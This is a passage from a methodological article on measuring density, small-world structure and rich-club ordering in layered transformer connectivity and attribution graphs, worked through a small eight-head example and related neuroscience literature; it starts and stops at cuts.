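A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 10,296 pairs of heads. Heads in the same layer can't influence each other, which rules out 66 pairs per layer, or 792 in total, and leaves the 9,504 possible edges counted earlier. These are about 46% of the 20,592 ordered pairs.

Adding MLP blocks makes the count depend on the model's design. Heads can influence the MLP block of their own layer in models with sequential blocks, such as Llama, but not in models with parallel blocks, such as Pythia.

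| Nodes in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads | Ordered pairs | Possible edges | Share possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 20,592 | 9,504 | 46.2% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, parallel | 24,180 | 11,154 | 46.1% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, sequential | 24,180 | 11,298 | 46.7% |
| Heads, one node for each of ten tokens | 2,072,160 | 522,720 | 25.2% |

The last row is lower because influence can't run back to earlier tokens. The sequential design adds only 144 edges, but they make new triangles possible. For example, a head in an earlier layer, a head in layer 5 and the layer 5 MLP block can form a triangle in a sequential model, but not in a parallel model, because there the layer 5 head and MLP block can't be linked.

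Rocchetti's equations describe a sequential block, but the study draws edges only from earlier layers to later ones. This rule suits Pythia-14M because its blocks are parallel. In a sequential model of the same size, it would leave out 24 possible edges from heads to the MLP blocks in their own layers.

Published densities often include impossible edges in the denominator. Rocchetti's graph has up to 30 nodes, and the study divides the number of edges by the number of ordered pairs, which is 870 when all the nodes are present. Only 375 edges are possible, so the density of the full graph can't exceed 43%. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for attribution graphs, where density can't exceed 50% because influence runs one way. Dividing by the number of possible edges instead makes densities easier to compare across designs.

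### Thresholds, densities and weights

Most components have at least a slight influence on most later ones. If every influence counts as an edge, nearly every possible edge is present and nearly every shortest path is one step long. A researcher can keep only the edges above a fixed strength, only the strongest edges up to a fixed share of the total, or all the edges with their weights.

Van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, found that fixed cut-offs, fixed densities and weighted edges all fail to make comparisons fully reliable. With a fixed cut-off, a network with stronger influences overall gets more edges, which changes both clustering and path length. Fixing the density removes this difference, but a weakly connected network then includes edges that are just noise, while a strongly connected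 one loses real edges. Weighted edges avoid the cut-off, but differences in overall strength still affect the statistics.

At a fixed density, larger graphs have a higher average degree. Keeping a quarter of all pairs gives each head about 36 edges on average in a model with 144 heads, and about 128 in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads.

*Looking Inside LLMs* keeps a quarter of all pairs of heads as edges in every model. It allows edges between heads in the same layer, which is legitimate in a functional graph. But Llama-3.2-1B has 7,936 same-layer pairs, enough to make up 24% of the 32,704 edges kept. If heads in the same layer tend to be similar, each layer will form a cluster and raise the clustering coefficient.

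Brain research has no standard density. *Combining network topology and information theory to construct representative brain networks* uses 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, all within the range common in that field. *Looking Inside LLMs* tried several densities and chose 25% because it gave consistent comparisons of the small-world index (SWI) across model families, so the choice of density depended on the statistic under study.

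Ranking edges also assumes that their strengths are comparable. *Looking Inside LLMs* computes several canonical correlations for each pair of heads, transforms them to give high values more weight, and adds them up. Sixty correlations of 0.5 therefore score higher (about 33) than ten of 0.95 (about 18), so a head whose activity varies in many independent ways could become a hub even though none of its correlations is strong. Rocchetti's measure removes one component and compares the direction of a later component's output before and after. It ignores changes in size, so an edge has zero strength if the output shrinks by half but keeps its direction.

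When comparing models, it is sensible to start by keeping a fixed share of the possible edges in each graph and to run a weighted analysis alongside. Researchers can later test robustness by repeating the comparison at a range of densities. A fixed cut-off on strength is reasonable when the strengths have a meaningful scale, for example when the researcher has measured how large an effect noise alone produces.

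### An eight-head example

The remaining choices are easier to follow on a small graph. This one has four layers, A to D, with two heads in each, and 12 edges.

| Head | Sends edges to | In-degree | Out-degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1, B2, C1, D1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | B1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | C1, C2, D1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B2 | C1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C1 | D1, D2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C2 | D1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
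| D1 | none | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D2 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Layer order rules out edges between heads in the same layer, which removes four of the 28 pairs of heads. Half of the remaining 24 possible edges are present, so the density is 50%. Dividing by all 56 ordered pairs would give 21%.

### Direction

If the researcher ignores direction, D1 and D2 are two steps apart through C1, but neither can influence the other because both are in the last layer. Similarly, A2 reaches B2 in three steps by going forward to B1, back to A1 and forward to B2, but information could not take that route within one pass through the model.

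Rubinov and Sporns explain that brain researchers often use undirected graphs because imaging methods can't directly detect the direction of a connection, and because many connections in the cortex run both ways. Neither reason applies to effective connectivity in a transformer, where the direction is known and edges never run both ways between the same two components.

Ignoring edge direction distorts clustering less than it distorts path length. In a layered graph, every undirected triangle corresponds to a directed one, in which an early component influences a middle one and both influence a later one, but an undirected path may not correspond to any directed path. He et al. use an undirected clustering formula on directed attribution graphs, which is defensible if they say so. Path lengths and efficiency for effective connectivity should follow edge direction.

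### From strength to distance

Every edge in an unweighted graph is one step long, but in a weighted graph a stronger edge should be shorter. Rubinov and Sporns describe length as inversely related to weight. A common choice is one divided by the weight, but this can make the wrong route the shortest.

In the eight-head graph, suppose the edges from A1 to B1, B1 to C1 and C1 to D1 each have strength 0.8, the direct edge from A1 to D1 has strength 0.3, and all other edges are very weak. The direct edge has length 1/0.3 = 3.33 and the three-step route has length 3/0.8 = 3.75, so the direct edge counts as the shortest path. But if the strengths are linear direct effects, the effect along the three-step route is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, which is larger than the direct edge's 0.3.

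Using the negative logarithm of each strength as the edge's length solves this, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying strengths. The indirect route then has a length of 0.67 and the direct edge 1.20. This works only if no strength exceeds one, because a strength above one would give a negative length. Dividing all the strengths by the largest ensures this, but it also adds the same amount to every edge's length, which favours routes with fewer steps.

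Neither formula measures transmission in a functional graph, where, as Rubinov and Sporns point out, a path is only a sequence of statistical associations.

### Pairs with no route between them

In the directed eight-head graph, 35 of the 56 ordered pairs have no route. Layer order rules out 32 of them. The other three, A2 to B2, B2 to C2 and C2 to D2, could have had an edge but don't.

Leaving unreachable pairs out of the average path length can make paths appear shorter when the graph loses a connection. The average over the 21 reachable pairs is 1.48 steps. Removing the edge from C1 to D2 makes D2 unreachable from every other head, and the average falls to 1.31. Treating unreachable pairs as infinitely far apart is no better, because the average is then always infinite.

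Global efficiency avoids both problems by averaging the inverse of the distance between each pair of nodes, counting unreachable pairs as zero. *Looking Inside LLMs* follows this convention. The two measures also differ on connected graphs, because long paths affect characteristic path length most, while short paths affect efficiency most.

Efficiency, like density, depends on which pairs the denominator counts. If the average covers all 56 ordered pairs, the efficiency of the eight-head graph can't exceed 24/56, or 43%, even when every possible edge is present. Averaging over only the 24 pairs that could be connected raises the maximum to one, and a pair then contributes zero only when a route was possible but absent.

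### Pruning towards the output

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. To make such graphs readable, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, keep only the parts that most influence the model's output. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering its target:

$$p_{s\to t} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|}$$

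The influence $I_s$ of a node $s$ is then

$$I_s = \sum_t p_{s\to t}\, I_t$$

where an output node starts with an influence equal to the probability of its token. The calculation works backwards from the output and includes every route. Ameisen and colleagues keep the top nodes that together hold about 80% of the influence. They then score each remaining edge by $p_{s\to t} I_t$ and keep those that account for about 98% of the total. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary.

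The procedure can remove hubs. Suppose D1 alone determines the output of the eight-head graph, and all edges are equally strong. A1 then has an influence of 0.71, B1 0.58, A2 0.29, C1 and C2 0.25 each, B2 0.08 and D2 zero. An 80% threshold keeps A1, B1, A2 and D1. It removes C1, although no head has more edges, and keeps A2, which has a single edge, because A2 supplies half the input to B1. Four of the 12 edges remain.

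A threshold is less abrupt in a large graph, but it selects in the same way. It removes features that mainly affect something other than the chosen output and keeps nodes because they have routes to that output. Short paths that converge on a few late nodes may therefore result from pruning.

Pruning also changes the graph's size and density. In *Circuit Tracing*, it typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Average degree therefore falls about fiftyfold, and density falls about fivefold because the number of possible edges falls about a hundredfold. The pruning threshold has a large effect too. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports about 585 features at a threshold of 0.7 and between 40 and 80 at 0.4 with the same model and software, although the prompts differed.

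Selecting components by how well they reproduce a model's output can change which layers the graph represents. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, searched for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly nodes from early layers, could reproduce the most probable part of the output. A graph chosen this way may have a core of early components only because of the selection rule.

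He et al. compute density and clustering after pruning and use them to predict whether a line of generated code is correct. Correct and incorrect lines also differed in their number of active features, so some of the difference in clustering may reflect how many features survived pruning rather than how they were connected.

If memory allows, the researcher should compute the statistics on the full graph. For long prompts there may be no full graph, because Ameisen and colleagues sometimes trace inputs only for the most influential nodes. If a full graph exists but must be pruned, the researcher can randomise the full graph first and then prune each random version by the same rule, so that the comparison accounts for pruning.

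## Computing small-world coefficients on a layered graph

Small-world statistics combine clustering, path length and efficiency. We can compute each by hand in the eight-head graph. If we ignore direction for now, the graph has 12 edges among 28 pairs of heads.

A head's clustering is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked. For a head $i$ with $k_i$ neighbours and $e_i$ edges among them,

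$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}$$

and the clustering coefficient $C$ is the average over all heads. A1 has four neighbours, which make six pairs. Four of those pairs are linked, so A1 scores 0.667, as does D1. B1 and C1 score 0.4. B2 and C2 have two neighbours each, and these are linked, so both score one. A2 and D2 have a single neighbour and count as zero by convention. The average is 0.517.

Path length and efficiency use the distance $d_{ij}$, the number of steps on the shortest path between two heads. In a graph with $n$ nodes,

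$$L = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} d_{ij}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

Twelve pairs of heads are one step apart, twelve are two steps apart and four are three steps apart. This gives an $L$ of 48/28, or 1.714, and an $E$ of 0.690.

### Why the raw values are uninformative

The eight-head graph has a clustering coefficient $C$ of 0.517. If 12 edges fall at random among the 28 pairs of heads, $C$ averages about 0.38, so by this comparison the graph looks 36% more clustered than chance.

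But random placement also changes how many edges each head has. Only 34 graphs give every head the same degree as in the original. Their clustering coefficients all lie between 0.500 and 0.517, and the original graph's is just 1% above their average. $L$ is 1.714 in 32 of these graphs and 1.750 in the other two. The values vary so little because the degrees force the four heads with the most edges to link to one another and the other four to link only to them. The graphs can differ only in which of the top four each other head links to. Four of the 34 have no edges within a layer, and all four have the same $C$ and $L$.

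Larger graphs allow far more arrangements of edges once the degrees are fixed. Still, $C$ and $L$ can't be interpreted without a null value, and a 36% excess under one null model can disappear under another.

### The small-world coefficient

Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’*, turned the comparison into a single number, now usually written

$$\sigma = \frac{C/C_{\text{null}}}{L/L_{\text{null}}}$$

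Humphries and Gurney called a network small-world if σ exceeds one. Watts and Strogatz's figures for the worm *C. elegans* give a σ of (0.28/0.05)/(2.65/2.25), or about 4.8. Humphries and Gurney's null model kept only the number of nodes and edges. Many later studies also keep every node's degree, so σ values from different studies may not be comparable. With a null model that keeps degrees, the eight-head graph has a σ of 1.01.

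Clustering also has two definitions. It can be averaged over nodes, or pooled by taking the share of all pairs of neighbours in the graph that are linked. In the eight-head graph the pooled value is 18 of 34, or 0.529, close to the average of 0.517. The two can differ widely in networks with large hubs. For one map of the Internet, Humphries and Gurney report a σ of 98 with pooled clustering and 1,093 with averaged clustering. For a freshwater food web, σ was 1.7 with pooled clustering and 0.74 with averaged clustering, so the web counted as a small world only under the pooled definition.

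σ also tends to grow with the size of the graph. In a random graph, $C_{\text{null}}$ is roughly the average degree divided by the number of nodes. Suppose two models have 144 and 1,024 heads, and in both graphs heads have 20 edges on average and $C$ is 0.4. The null value is 0.14 for the small model and 0.02 for the large one, so clustering is about 3 times the null value in one and 20 times in the other. Across 27 real networks, Humphries and Gurney found that σ rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes. In simulations by Telesford, Joyce and colleagues (2011), in *The Ubiquity of Small-World Networks*, the highest σ went from 3 to 223 as networks grew from 100 to 10,000 nodes. This matters for the proposal in *A Path Already Walked* to look for distributed routing as models grow wider, because σ could rise with width even if the organisation of the graph stayed the same.

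Keeping the same density in every graph largely removes the dependence on size, but density then limits how far clustering can exceed its null value. $C_{\text{null}}$ in a random graph is about equal to the density, and $C$ can't exceed one, so clustering can be at most about four times its null value at 25% density and twenty times at 5%. As density approaches 100%, all graphs approach the same clustering and path length, and σ approaches one. *Effects of parcellation and threshold on brain connectivity measures* reports σ significantly above one in a network of brain regions when fewer than 10% of connections were present.

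A small denominator can also dominate σ. Telesford and colleagues compare two networks with similar path lengths. One has a clustering coefficient of 0.5 and a null value of 0.01, and the other has 0.05 and 0.001. They get the same σ, although the first is ten times as clustered. In the same paper's brain scans, the clustering of the random graphs accounted for more than 99% of the variation in σ between people, compared with about 41% for the clustering of the actual brain networks. Two groups in that study differed significantly in σ but not in $C$ or $L$.

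### Comparing with a lattice as well

σ tests whether clustering is higher than in a random graph, but not whether it is close to that of a regular lattice, such as Watts and Strogatz's ring. Telesford and colleagues therefore proposed

$$\omega = \frac{L_{\text{null}}}{L} - \frac{C}{C_{\text{latt}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{latt}}$ is the clustering of a lattice-like version of the same network, made by swapping edges to maximize clustering while preserving every node's degree. Values of ω near zero indicate a small world, negative values a lattice and positive values a random graph. They tested both measures on a network of football teams, whose lattice version had a σ of 3.49, which would make it a small world, but an ω of −0.60, which indicates a lattice.

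Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016), in *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, place the observed clustering and path length on scales that run between the lattice and random values:

$$\Delta_C = \frac{C_{\text{latt}}-C}{C_{\text{latt}}-C_{\text{null}}}, \qquad \Delta_L = \frac{L-L_{\text{null}}}{L_{\text{latt}}-L_{\text{null}}}, \qquad \text{SWP} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_C^2+\Delta_L^2}{2}}$$

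The small-world propensity (SWP) is 1 when clustering matches the lattice and path length matches the random graph. Muldoon and colleagues chose 0.6 as a practical threshold. The deviations in clustering and path length can be reported separately, so a reader can see whether low clustering or long paths lowered the score.

The small-world index in *Looking Inside LLMs* makes a different change. It keeps the random comparison but uses efficiency in place of path length:

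$$\text{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{null}}}\cdot\frac{E}{E_{\text{null}}}$$

*Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity* had earlier replaced path length with efficiency in the same way for brain networks. The index works on disconnected graphs, but like σ, it depends on clustering in the null graphs.

The table gives all four measures for three artificial graphs without layers. Each graph has 512 heads, as in Llama-3.2-1B, and a density of 25%, the value that *Looking Inside LLMs* used. The figures are approximate calculations.

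| Graph | σ | SWI | ω | SWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Ring, with each head linked to its 128 nearest | 2.1 | 2.5 | −0.30 | 0.29 |
| The same ring with a tenth of its edges moved at random | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

The last graph, the small world, has a lower SWI than the plain ring because moving edges reduces clustering more than it improves efficiency. In a random graph of this size and density, two heads have about 32 neighbours in common, so nearly every pair is one or two steps apart. $E$ is then 0.625, the highest value possible at a density of 25%. The efficiency ratio can therefore hardly exceed one, and even the ring's is 0.83, so SWI mostly measures clustering at this density.

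ω also does poorly here. Telesford and colleagues suggest treating values between −0.5 and 0.5 as small-world, which would include the plain ring. They warn that the range isn't fixed and that dense lattices can't reach very negative values, since their paths are already short. SWP is the only one of the four that clearly separates the small world from both other graphs. However, its denominators become tiny when the lattice and random values are close together, so small differences in path length can then produce large changes in the score.

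Keeping the edge weights avoids having to choose a density. A common weighted clustering coefficient counts each triangle as the geometric mean of its three edge weights. *Clustering in Complex Directed Networks* (Fagiolo, 2006) shows that when the weights are drawn uniformly at random between zero and one, the expected value of this coefficient is 42% of the unweighted one. A weighted coefficient therefore needs to be compared with a null model that keeps the weights.

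### Triangles under layer order

Every triangle in a transformer graph is feed-forward, because layer order rules out cycles in which A influences B, B influences C and C influences A.

Fagiolo's directed clustering coefficient allows for both kinds of triangle. For each pair of a node's neighbours it counts two possible edges, one in each direction. When no two nodes influence each other, the formula reduces to

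$$C_i^{D} = \frac{e_i}{k_i(k_i-1)} = \frac{C_i}{2}$$

The directed coefficient of a transformer graph is therefore half the undirected one and cannot exceed one half. In the eight-head graph it is 0.258. Comparing this with a brain network, where many connections run both ways, could wrongly suggest that the transformer has little clustering, when the difference comes only from the formula. Dividing by the coefficient of null graphs cancels the factor of two, provided that the null graphs also have no two-way edges.

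Layering also limits undirected clustering, because two neighbours in the same layer can't be linked. With every possible edge present, $C$ is 0.80 in the eight-head graph and 0.92 in a model with twelve layers of twelve heads. Counting only pairs of neighbours in different layers removes this effect and raises the eight-head graph's value from 0.517 to 0.575.

Fagiolo also splits clustering by a node's position in the triangle, and one of these versions is particularly useful for transformers. The "middleman" coefficient takes each case in which one head influences a second and the second influences a third, and asks how often the first also influences the third directly. Layer order always permits that edge, so the coefficient can reach one. The eight-head graph has 14 two-step routes, and a direct edge accompanies six of them, or 43%. (This pools the routes. Fagiolo averages over nodes.)

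In an effective graph, then, a high middleman clustering coefficient means that an intermediate head usually adds to a direct influence instead of being the only link between two others. The two routes might be redundant, or they might carry different information, both of which the later head needs. Total effects distort this coefficient the most, since they can add a direct edge to every two-step route.

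### Paths under layer order

Every step of a directed path moves to a later layer, so the path can't have more steps than the number of layers it crosses. If two heads in adjacent layers have no edge between them, no directed path can connect them, although an undirected path through a third head could.

The undirected distance in an effective graph measures how closely two heads are related through shared sources and targets, as well as through one head's influence on the other. It may help find heads that work with the same information, but not trace how information travels. A functional graph has only undirected distances.

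*A Path Already Walked* presents σ as suitable for the simplest case, a connected undirected graph, and asks for a declared path convention when some pairs are disconnected. In a directed transformer graph, at least half of all ordered pairs are always disconnected. One standard remedy for undirected networks is to measure only the largest connected part. This would fail for directed paths because no two heads can reach each other in both directions, so the largest mutually reachable part is a single head. One can still average over reachable pairs or use efficiency, but these two methods can give opposite results when the null model ignores layer order.

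Take a model with twelve layers of twelve heads and place a quarter of its 9,504 possible edges at random. Then compare it with random directed graphs that have as many heads and edges but no layers. By a rough calculation, the results are:

| | Layered random graph | Null graphs without layers |
|---|---|---|
| Directed clustering | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| Path length, reachable pairs only | 1.74 | 2.02 |
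| Efficiency, all ordered pairs | 0.24 | 0.54 |

σ is about 1.15, which would make the graph slightly small-world, while SWI is about 0.45. Neither number reflects any organisation beyond the layers, because the edges are random. Leaving out unreachable pairs makes paths look short, while counting them as zero makes efficiency look low. If the null graphs obey the same layer order, these effects cancel and both measures are close to one.

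This difficulty doesn't usually arise in studies of directed brain networks. *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex* computes σ and ω with directed clustering and path lengths, which works because many routes in the cortex run both ways.

ω and SWP need one more adjustment, to the lattice. The usual algorithm lists the nodes in order and swaps edges so that they join nodes close together in the list. If the list runs layer by layer, the closest pairs are heads in the same layer, which a transformer can't link. The lattice could then be more clustered than any permitted graph, making the real one look too random. A suitable lattice would allow only swaps that keep edges between different layers, so that each head ends up linked to heads in the nearest layers.

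In a dense graph, path length may provide little information even with a correct null model. In that case, the small-world claim rests on clustering alone. *A Path Already Walked* warns that dense attention can make some efficiency statistics trivial.

### Why correlation graphs are clustered

All four measures share a bias on functional graphs. If head X has a correlation of 0.8 with head Y, and Y has a correlation of 0.8 with head Z, then the correlation between X and Z is at least 0.28. If X and Z are related only through Y, it is 0.64. A threshold of 0.6 then produces a triangle from what may be only two underlying links.

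Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, measured the effect in a simulation. They linked 100 units at random, with a probability of 10% for each pair. Each unit's activity depended on its own previous activity, that of the units linked to it, and noise. After 300 time steps, they correlated the units' activity and kept enough of the strongest correlations as edges to match the density of the real links. Clustering was 0.108 in the graph of real links and 0.236 in the correlation graph. Path length was almost the same in both, so σ was 2.04 even though the units were linked at random.

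More data doesn't remove this bias. Hlinka and colleagues also calculated the correlations that an infinitely long recording would give, and σ remained above one across most of the settings they tried. σ generally rose as they kept fewer edges, reaching the hundreds in extreme cases.

Short recordings add a separate problem. *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks* (2012) reports apparent small worlds in correlations between entirely independent processes, and attributes them to the finite length of the recordings. According to *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012) also found small-world properties among independent processes in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*. They also found that correlations between two neighbours of a node are in practice much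 higher than the theoretical minimum.

Hlinka and a larger group extended the argument to real brain and climate data in 2017. The 2018 blog post *Spurious modular structure in functional brain networks* quotes a conclusion that "most, if not all" of the effect in the brain data comes from this bias.

The canonical correlations in *Looking Inside LLMs* are likely to have a similar bias, because two heads that both correlate strongly with a third will tend to correlate with each other. Keeping the degrees in the null model doesn't remove this bias, because shuffling edges breaks up triangles that the similarity measure tends to create. The real graph would therefore look more clustered than the shuffled ones even if the underlying links were random. A difference in SWI between two models could still be informative if the bias were the same in both. But in simulations by Hlinka and colleagues,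 the bias changed with the density of the underlying links, which may differ between models.

Some methods reduce the bias by taking other nodes into account when they estimate each link. *Inferring network properties from time series* reports that a multivariate form of transfer entropy, which measures how much one signal's past helps predict another's future, largely overcomes the bias when the recordings are long enough. In simulations in *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data*, pairwise correlation overestimated σ for all four kinds of network tested. Shrinkage and the lasso, two statistical methods that suppress weak or uncertain links, were more accurate.

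### Biases that remain with measured influence

Path patching avoids the correlation bias because it holds Y fixed when testing X's direct effect on Z. Strong effects from X to Y and from Y to Z therefore don't imply an edge from X to Z.

Other sources of clustering remain, such as any tendency for influence to be stronger between nearby layers. A head with an unusually large output may also have strong edges to most later heads. Such hubs can determine much of the clustering, as they do in the eight-head graph.

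The choice of components can also create clusters. *From brain to earth and climate systems* shows in simulations that spatial sampling and common ways of analysing the recordings can together be enough to produce signs of a small world. The closest equivalent in a transformer is a set of near-duplicate features.

Uncertain edges are also a concern when a graph is built from few prompts. *Topological structures are consistently overestimated in functional complex networks* found that, in recordings of electrical brain activity, treating the estimated links as certain gave higher values for four of six common network measures than allowing for their uncertainty. Efficiency was one of the exceptions, because random networks already have the highest efficiency. A researcher can rebuild the transformer graph from different samples of prompts to see how much $C$ and $E$ change.

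### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists disagree about whether calling a brain a small world is informative, and one objection is that almost every network qualifies. Humphries and Gurney could calculate σ with pooled clustering for 27 networks, including networks of company directors, food webs and software, and all 27 scored above one. Telesford and colleagues argue that σ classifies nearly any network as small-world unless it is completely random.

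By 2016 the doubts were prominent enough to appear in paper titles, such as Papo and colleagues' *Beware of the Small-World Neuroscientist!* and Hilgetag and Goulas's *Is the brain really a small-world network?* Bassett and Bullmore reviewed the concept's foundations the same year in *Small-World Brain Networks Revisited*.

Muldoon, Bassett and colleagues used SWP to try to settle the question. They examined five networks from humans, cats, macaques and worms, and concluded that brain and neuronal networks generally have small-world properties. But *C. elegans*, one of the original examples of a small-world network, had the lowest score. Its unweighted network scored just below 0.6, almost entirely because of low clustering. Its clustering of 0.28 is far above that of a random graph, but a ring with about 14 neighbours per node would reach 0.69. The worm's network is therefore strongly small-world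 by σ but only weakly so by SWP.

The functional importance of small-worldness is also unsettled. Humphries and Gurney expected a network with the highest possible σ to be ideal for passing messages quickly to every node. But they found that the real networks they studied had a lower σ than their size allowed, and suggested that a system's function might require a different arrangement. The question is especially difficult for transformers because the model may not use a short path that exists in the graph.

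Muldoon and colleagues consider the degree of small-world structure more useful than a yes-or-no label, and Telesford and colleagues caution against ending an analysis with a summary statistic. A transformer study can follow both recommendations by reporting $C$, directed $E$ and their null values separately, alongside any combined score. Readers can then tell whether a high σ comes from the model's clustering, its paths or an unusually low null value.

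## Computing rich-club ordering on a layered graph

Clustering and path length average over all the heads in a graph. The rich-club coefficient φ measures only how densely the heads with the most edges are linked to one another. For a degree cut-off $k$,

$$\phi(k) = \frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}(N_{>k}-1)}$$

where $N_{>k}$ is the number of nodes with more than $k$ edges and $E_{>k}$ is the number of edges among those nodes. The normalised coefficient divides φ by its average in the null graphs:

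$$\phi_{\text{norm}}(k) = \frac{\phi(k)}{\phi_{\text{null}}(k)} = \frac{E_{>k}}{E^{\text{null}}_{>k}}$$

The second equality holds for a degree-preserving null model because the same nodes pass the cut-off in every random graph, so the number of pairs cancels. A value above one means the hubs have more edges between them than the null model predicts.

The result is a curve with one value for each cut-off. Definitions differ slightly at the boundary. Kruse, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying rich clubs in spatiotemporal interaction networks*, for example, include nodes whose degree equals the cut-off. Using the stricter rule, the eight-head graph gives these values, ignoring direction:

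| Cut-off $k$ | Heads with more than $k$ edges | Edges among them | φ | Normalised φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all eight | 12 of 28 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 1 | A1, B1, B2, C1, C2, D1 | 10 of 15 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | A1, B1, C1, D1 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B1, C1 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four hubs, meaning the heads of degree 4 or more, are all linked to each other because their degrees force it. The hubs' degrees add up to 18 and those of the other four heads to only 6, so 12 of the hubs' edge ends must connect to other hubs. That makes six edges, one for every pair of hubs. The same six edges therefore appear in all 34 graphs with these degrees, so the normalised coefficient is exactly one and the links are not evidence of rich-club ordering.

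### Why the raw coefficient rises

Degrees rarely determine the edges so completely, but they raise φ in almost any graph. In a sparse random graph with fixed degrees, the probability that two nodes are linked is roughly the product of their degrees divided by twice the number of edges. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, keeping 5% of the 9,504 possible edges leaves about 475. If we ignore layers, two heads of average degree (6.6) are linked with a probability of about 5%. For two heads of degree 20, the probability is about 42%.

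φ rises even when every edge has the same probability, as Colizza and colleagues showed. Some nodes then have more edges than others just by luck, and a node that passes a high cut-off often does so partly because of its edges to other nodes that pass it.

The curve is also noisy at its upper end, where few heads remain. Three heads form only three pairs, so adding or removing one edge changes φ by 1/3. Smith, Hacker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Rich Clubs and Configuration Models on General Directed Hypergraphs*, therefore pair the normalised curve with a significance test. The test also has to account for the many cut-offs tried.

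### The ceiling set by layer order

Two hubs in the same layer can't influence each other. If $n_l$ of the $n$ hubs are in layer $l$, the largest number of edges they can share is

$$E_{\max} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} - \sum_l \frac{n_l(n_l-1)}{2}$$

For 12 hubs spread evenly over different numbers of layers, the ceiling is:

| Layers containing the hubs | Most edges possible, of 66 pairs | Highest possible φ |
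|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 54 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 66 | 1 |

A null model that ignores layers can hide a real club because it can link pairs of hubs that the architecture keeps unconnected. Suppose that 12 hubs lie in two layers, six in each, and share all 36 edges that the architecture allows. If the null graphs link each pair of hubs with a probability of 60%, they contain about 40 edges among the hubs, and the normalised φ is 0.91. The hubs then appear less densely linked than chance would predict, even though they have every permitted edge. If the null graphs applied the same 60% only to the 36 permitted pairs, they would contain about 22 edges, and the normalised φ would be 1.67.

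Dividing by the number of permitted pairs when computing φ makes the raw value easier to interpret, since a fully linked set of hubs then scores one. The division doesn't change the normalised value, which stays at 0.91, because the denominator is the same for the real and random graphs and cancels. Correcting the normalised value requires a null model that obeys layer order.

### In-degree, out-degree and total degree

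In a directed graph, hubs can be the heads with the most outgoing edges, the most incoming edges or the most edges overall. In the eight-head graph, A1 has the highest out-degree and no incoming edges, while D1 has the highest in-degree and no outgoing ones. These differences partly reflect the heads' layers. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a first-layer head has 132 possible targets and a last-layer head has none. Ranking by out-degree therefore favours early heads, and ranking by in-degree favours late ones.

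Comparing a layered graph with null graphs that ignore layers can create a rich club from random edges. Suppose a quarter of the 9,504 possible edges are placed at random. By a rough calculation, 12 of the 14 heads with the highest out-degree (about a tenth of all heads) are in the first two layers, and the 14 share about 17 edges. Random graphs that keep every head's in-degree and out-degree but ignore layers would give them only six or seven, so the normalised φ is well above two. This happens because a second-layer head can receive edges only from the first layer, which contains about half of the 14, while in the null graphs its few incoming edges can come from almost any head. The same effect occurs in reverse in the last layers when heads are ranked by in-degree.

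Dividing each head's out-degree by its number of possible targets only partly solves the problem. A head in layer 11 has only 12 possible targets, so its share of edges varies by chance much more than that of a first-layer head with 132. The ranking would favour late heads that happened to have a few extra edges. Choosing the top heads within each layer is safer, but those heads are hubs only relative to their own layer and may not be the best-connected in the model.

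Total degree is the best default because it has the same maximum for every head: each can be linked to the 132 heads in other layers. It can still favour the middle layers when influence is stronger between nearby layers, so a rich club based on total degree also needs a null model that preserves the density of links between each pair of layers.

Direction also affects the result in nervous systems, which have no strict layer order. Smith and colleagues compared wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly larva and part of the mouse visual cortex each with 1,000 random graphs that approximately preserved in-degrees and out-degrees. All three had a rich club by in-degree, but none had one by out-degree. Earlier studies of these animals analysed only total degree. One of them found a total-degree club in the fly larva, but Smith and colleagues did not. They think this is probably because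 the earlier study included all four types of connection between neurons, while theirs included only connections from axons to dendrites. Changing the definition of an edge could also make a club appear or disappear in a transformer graph.

### Weighted rich clubs

Hubs might share no more edges than expected but have unusually strong edges between them. To measure this, Opsahl, Colizza and colleagues (2008), in *Prominence and control*, define

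$$\phi^{w}(r) = \frac{W_{>r}}{\sum_{l=1}^{E_{>r}} w^{\text{rank}}_{l}}$$

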